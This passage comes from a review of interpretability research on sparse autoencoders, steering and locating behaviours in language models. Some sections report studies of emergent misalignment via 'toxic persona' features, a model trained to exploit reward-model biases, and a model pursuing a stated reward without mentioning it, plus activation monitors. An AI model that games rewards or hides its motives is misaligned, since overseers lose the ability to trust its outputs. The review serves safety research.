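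Other remedies change what the autoencoder has to reconstruct. A few tokens in a text can have extremely large activations, mostly along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes that direction before training and adds it back after reconstruction. This lowered the error in the remaining activation in every model tested, by 0.8 to 33.9 per cent, probably because the autoencoder no longer uses features to represent that direction.

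*ReSAE* (2026) replaces several layers' activations with autoencoder reconstructions at once. In Pythia-1.4B, its autoencoders explained less of the variance in activations than ordinary ones, but they preserved the model's predictions better when each layer's reconstruction started from the original activation. With four layers replaced, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 at best. When errors from earlier layers passed into later ones, ordinary autoencoders did better than the new ones with very few active features but worse with 160 or more.

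Better reconstruction also does little to ensure that the effects of single features add up. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours. Reconstruction error barely correlated with mistakes about the direction of features' joint effects (−0.11 to −0.01), while a direct measure of how far the separate effects failed to add up correlated with them at 0.27 to 0.43. Researchers who add up single-feature effects to build a circuit therefore cannot rely on low reconstruction error as a check.

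### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a general feature into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a lower-case "l". An experimenter who removes only one will miss the words covered by the other, but both features are easy to recognise.

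Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a specific feature takes over the role of a general one on some inputs. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and the token "snake" activates both. As in the earlier example of red squares, the sparsity penalty favours using one combined feature with strength 1.41 over two features with strength 1 each. The dictionary still needs a "starts with S" feature for words such as "sun", but that feature is now inactive on "snake":

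| Token and dictionary | "Starts with S" feature | "Snake" feature | S signal left after zeroing "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "snake", separate features | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "snake", with absorption | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the problem. An experimenter who zeroes the "starts with S" feature will find that the model can no longer spell "sun" but can still spell "snake", and may conclude that it uses a different mechanism to spell "snake". Zeroing the "snake" feature does not solve this, because it removes information about the animal along with the letter.

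Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they were active independently, but when one was active only if another was, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in such a hierarchy.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. One feature in layer 3 was active on most words beginning with "S" but not on "short". On that word, another feature was active that seemed to represent only the word "short" in its various forms. Its direction overlapped only a fifth as much with a probe for the letter as the main feature's did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the signal. Zeroing it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer.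 After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, which confirms that the feature was supplying the letter.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger dictionaries had less reconstruction error but tended to have more absorption, as did dictionaries with fewer active features per token. Changing the size or sparsity did not solve it, and they suggest building hierarchies into the dictionary instead. One can also look for every feature that overlaps with a probe's direction, as their test does, but this requires labelled examples, which dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

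Neurons are not subject to this kind of absorption, because nobody fits them to activations with a sparsity penalty. A neuron may still be inactive on some inputs that its description covers, but that exception comes from the model rather than from the tool used to study it.

### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a model has one true set of features, dictionaries trained from different seeds should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing the features of two dictionaries. A pair counted as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two features' reading directions and between their writing directions.

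Dictionaries of 131,000 features from separate training runs on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Among nine dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a single training run probably misses meaningful features.

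Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. The type of autoencoder also mattered. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent overlap, but with smaller dictionaries that used ReLU and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. A low reconstruction error does not guarantee agreement. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, the error can stop improving while dictionaries from different seeds still have little in common.

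Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that fail to reappear matter. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is a higher rate than Paulo and Belrose found, but this study used a smaller dictionary and matched features only by their writing directions. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

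Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. Many unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

The subspaces spanned by unstable features reappeared, even though the individual features seldom did. This can happen because many sets of directions can describe the same subspace. On a flat map, for example, one can give a location by its distance north and east, or by its distance along two other perpendicular lines. If two dictionaries use different lines, none of their features match, yet they contain the same information. Where this happens, the subspace is a better candidate for a unit than any single feature.

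To address this, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and remained competitive on standard tests. This method makes the choice of features less arbitrary, but it requires training several autoencoders and does not determine the right dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who argue that features are not fundamental units, because they change with the size of the dictionary. Some features can also be divided further. Chanin and colleagues cite an example in which a second autoencoder split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

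A circuit made of features describes the model in terms of one dictionary, and a dictionary trained with a different seed or size may give a different list of parts. Neurons avoid this problem because everyone who studies the same model has the same neurons.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well short descriptions predict when its features are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A judge model read each feature's description and decided whether marked words in a passage activated the feature. In many settings, features from random and trained models scored similarly, particularly in larger models. As a control, the researchers kept a model's trained weights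 but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance.

Features from random models may be easy to describe because a random network still passes on information about which word it has received, which lets a dictionary find features for particular words. These features did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, but not random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Dictionaries can therefore capture something that a model has learned, but a high description score does not show that they have. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

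In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the model intact and randomised part of the dictionary. In one version, the features' writing directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B, these dictionaries nearly matched fully trained ones on description scores (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on editing one fact about an entity while preserving others (0.73 against 0.72).

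The directions in these dictionaries were only partly random. A direction of length 1 can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of 0.6 in another direction, so training could change them considerably. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained dictionaries. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, random directions achieved between a third and a half of the improvement that trained ones did. A moderately good editing score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own variables.

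Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four designs each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. TopK was thus the best at finding known features, although it was the less stable design across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. One of the three weaker designs, the Matryoshka autoencoder, nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to capture both general and specific features. This test does not show whether nesting reduces absorption, because the artificial features were active independently.

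*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes causal analysis among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks, so experiments on raw units need random controls too.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers often run a model on many prompts and look for features whose activation varies with the behaviour. They may rank features by correlation, or by the difference in average activation between prompts that do and do not show the behaviour. They then change the highest-ranked features and expect the behaviour to change.

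A feature's correlation with the model's output can fail to predict the effect of intervening on that feature. Suppose two features always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. Both have the same correlation with the output, yet zeroing the first changes nothing. Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this result in October 2026. Observations on natural prompts cover only the combinations of activations that occur on those prompts. If an intervention moves an activation outside those combinations, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction.

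They tested how much this matters in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as factual recall and arithmetic. For each feature, they predicted the effect of an intervention by linear regression of the output on the feature's activation, and compared this prediction with a gradient estimate. For features chosen by a statistical test of importance, the median gradient estimate was only 3 to 5 per cent as large as the regression prediction. The effects of small real interventions closely matched the gradient estimates.

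In tests that zeroed single features, the regression predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, compared with over 90 per cent for gradients. The regression did worse than guessing would, partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. It used only the last token of the prompt, where many of the features were inactive. Averaging over all tokens removed most of this problem, though the regression still overestimated the effects.

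In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that ranked first in the statistical test barely changed this probability. Zeroing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration.

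Their remedy is to choose features by gradient estimates of their effects. On new prompts, removing sets chosen this way had larger effects than removing sets chosen by correlation or regression, for every model and task compared. The effects were also larger than for sets chosen by the statistical test in three of the four models. The estimates were less reliable for large changes. When the researchers moved activations along a feature's direction by five times its highest observed strength, most estimates were wrong by more than half their own size. Researchers who clamp features to several times their normal maximum, as Templeton and colleagues often did, therefore still need to measure the effect directly.

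Descriptions of raw units can also omit what the units do. For example, the description of the Llama neuron that promotes "John" did not mention that word. Gradient estimates can help to choose both neurons and features, but they can rank only the features that are in the dictionary. They therefore cannot single out a variable that the dictionary has left in the error term or absorbed into features for particular words.

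## Whether controlling a behaviour shows where it is located

Researchers often test whether a behaviour is located in a component by changing that component. If strengthening a feature makes a model lie, or editing an attention head makes it truthful, they take this as evidence that the behaviour is located there. Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show that the model needed the component for the behaviour, or that the component was the best one to edit.

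### Three claims about a unit

Suppose a model lies whenever $u + v$ is greater than 1, where $u$ and $v$ are the activations of two units, U and V. On ordinary prompts, $u$ is 2 when the model lies and 0 when it does not, while $v$ is always 0.

| Claim about a unit | Experiment | True of U? | True of V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can produce the behaviour | Strengthen it on prompts where the behaviour is absent | Yes | Yes |
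| The model ordinarily uses it | Set it to a neutral value on prompts where the behaviour occurs | Yes | No |
| No other unit would do as well | Make the best possible edit at other units and compare | No | No |

Adding 2 to either unit makes the model lie, so this experiment cannot show that only U is involved in ordinary lies. To test that, the experimenter has to remove only what a unit normally contributes. Larger changes can mislead. Setting V to −2, for example, also stops the lie, even though V had no part in it. Large changes can also create activations that the model never produces on its own. If removing a unit has no effect, the model may still have been using it, because other units can take over, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object task.

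Some applications need only the ability to control a behaviour. Marks and colleagues' SHIFT, for example, is useful if removing the chosen features makes a classifier fairer, even if other features would have worked too. Monitoring a behaviour by watching a few units is more demanding, because it only works if the behaviour cannot occur without those units.

### Editing located and random attention heads

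Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared edits at located heads with edits at random ones. They started from an existing method for making a model more truthful, and applied it to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Their test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method has three steps:

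1. At each head, train a probe to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones.
2. Select the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. At each selected head, subtract the average activation for untruthful answers from the average for truthful ones, and add a multiple of the result while the model writes its answer.

Wang and Veitch scored answers by multiplying ratings for truthfulness and informativeness, so a model could not score well by avoiding the question. They repeated the edit on 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the located heads gave much higher scores, and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

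This is weaker evidence that the located heads are special than it looks, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. At a head where the probe is inaccurate, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, so the edit could fail there even if a better one would succeed.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. Training raised the probability of the truthful answer relative to the other one. In each layer, the edit changed the residual stream $r$ to

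$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen heads, $W_h$ is the matrix that maps head $h$'s output to the residual stream, and $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer. The learned vectors $b_h$ determine what the edit adds through each chosen head, and the learned vector $a$ determines how strongly to add it.

With these edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as training all the heads in the same way. The same random sets that had failed with the simpler edit often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the result from training all the heads, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

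These edits are less local than they appear because the strength $a \cdot o$ depends on all 32 heads in the layer, even though the vectors $b_h$ are confined to the chosen heads. An edit at one head can therefore use information from the others, which may help explain why editing a single head worked for so many heads. The original inference still fails, since edits at the located heads could also use this information and did no better.

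The located heads did have a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure how the model ranks fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", but they do not consider this rigorous evidence. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. Their experiment covers one behaviour in one model and tests only edits, so it does not show whether Alpaca ordinarily uses the located heads. Ablating those heads while the model gives its normal answers could help determine this.

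### Steering with dictionary features

Steering means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the automatic labels of public sparse autoencoder features. It then tested whether each method could bring a concept into the models' answers to general instructions.

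A judge model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that only repeats "bridge" therefore scores 0, even though it mentions the concept. *AxBench* also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

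| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
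| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, prompting means asking a language model to rate how far the concept is present.

The features did worse than subtracting two averages, a method that needs labelled examples but no dictionary. Choosing features with labelled examples made them far better at detection and slightly worse at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. A direction that indicates when a concept is present may therefore be a poor way to make the model write about it.

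Prompting steered models best in *AxBench*, although it targets no particular internal unit. The benchmark ranks methods by how well they control behaviour, so a high score is weak evidence of where a model represents a concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the features' poor performance to their automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

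Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in a text, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded to the word "primary". When they greatly strengthened it, the model kept writing "school", as if continuing from "primary". Strengthening a feature for hair in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

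To find output features, they first convert each feature's direction into scores for the words in the vocabulary and take the top 20 tokens. They then strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and calculate

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest, $r$ is that token's rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The score is high if strengthening the feature makes the model likely to produce one of the feature's 20 tokens. Input features were concentrated in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, and few features were both.

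Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without the filter, in the new test | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

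Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. That is roughly the improvement over the scores in *AxBench*, but much of it was present before they applied the filter. In their own test, the filter raised the score of the unfiltered features by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. It also appears to remove the concepts whose features scored poorly, while the averages for the other methods include them.

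The results still show that the choice of feature matters a lot for steering. They are weaker evidence of location, because the output score selects features for their ability to produce certain words. A feature late in the network may promote "hair" without contributing to the earlier processing that led the model to mention hair.

Later studies also found that how features are selected affects how well they steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought features close to LoRA's performance on *AxBench* by selecting and labelling them with supervision, though needing supervision removes part of the appeal of dictionaries. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that steering with more of the top-ranked features did not consistently help and, beyond a certain number, could make the result worse. In preliminary work, Anthropic's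 *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links this behaviour to features that represent misaligned personas (characters a model can imitate). Among these, a "toxic persona" feature had a particularly strong effect on the behaviour.

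The researchers steered models with these features in both directions. Amplifying the toxic persona feature increased misalignment relative to the unsteered model, which shows that the feature can produce the behaviour. Suppressing it reduced misalignment, which suggests that misaligned models use the feature, provided that the suppression removes only the feature's normal activity and does not push past it, as with unit V.

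Observing the feature without changing it also provides evidence that models ordinarily use it. Its activity distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones and sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before tests of the model's answers detected it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Fine-tuning on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62 per cent of cases, and reduced the rate of misalignment in misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains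 and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares steering in the persona subspace with steering in random subspaces of the same size. Comparing only steered and unsteered models would not show that persona features are special, since steering in other directions might also change the rate of misalignment. This control is essential because of superposition: if features overlap, changing an arbitrary subspace will change some of them too. The researchers also identified the subspace before creating any misaligned models, so they could not simply have been describing the effects of fine-tuning.

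The same paper cites earlier work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. This result suggests that fine-tuning tends to follow a common route, but it does not rule out others.

### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. They train the two together to minimise

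$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable, so they first train both copies on summaries written by another model. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations.

To test a description, researchers edit it and use the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation:

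$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. Without the intervention, the model ended the line with "rabbit". With a strong enough intervention, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

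Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the intervention may just have promoted that word. A second test avoids this problem. The model received a statement that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user then asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward statement, then applied the resulting change at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random control change, and every answer was still a number.

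This is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not include the new answer. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and the settings used to generate answers, and it did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

Neither test locates the behaviour more precisely than a layer and a token. The edit can change every coordinate of the activation there, and the method cannot show which part of an activation led to a particular phrase. In the rhyme test, replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located that model's planning of rhymes.

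Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the model used Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. These examples were independent evidence for the cause that the descriptions had suggested.

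Another test compared the method with a sparse autoencoder as a tool for AI agents that investigate other models. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with access to the method's written descriptions could find this motive without seeing the model's training data. The autoencoder's features did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive that connected them.

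The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is reading, and further training did not reduce them. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, or when they recur at several tokens. The verbaliser could also add inferences that are not in the activation. The method takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens of text for each activation.

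### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it had changed direction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had mainly worked towards understanding neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring models' activations.

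One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier. Monitors that inspect a model's activations can help catch problems that reading its outputs might miss, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
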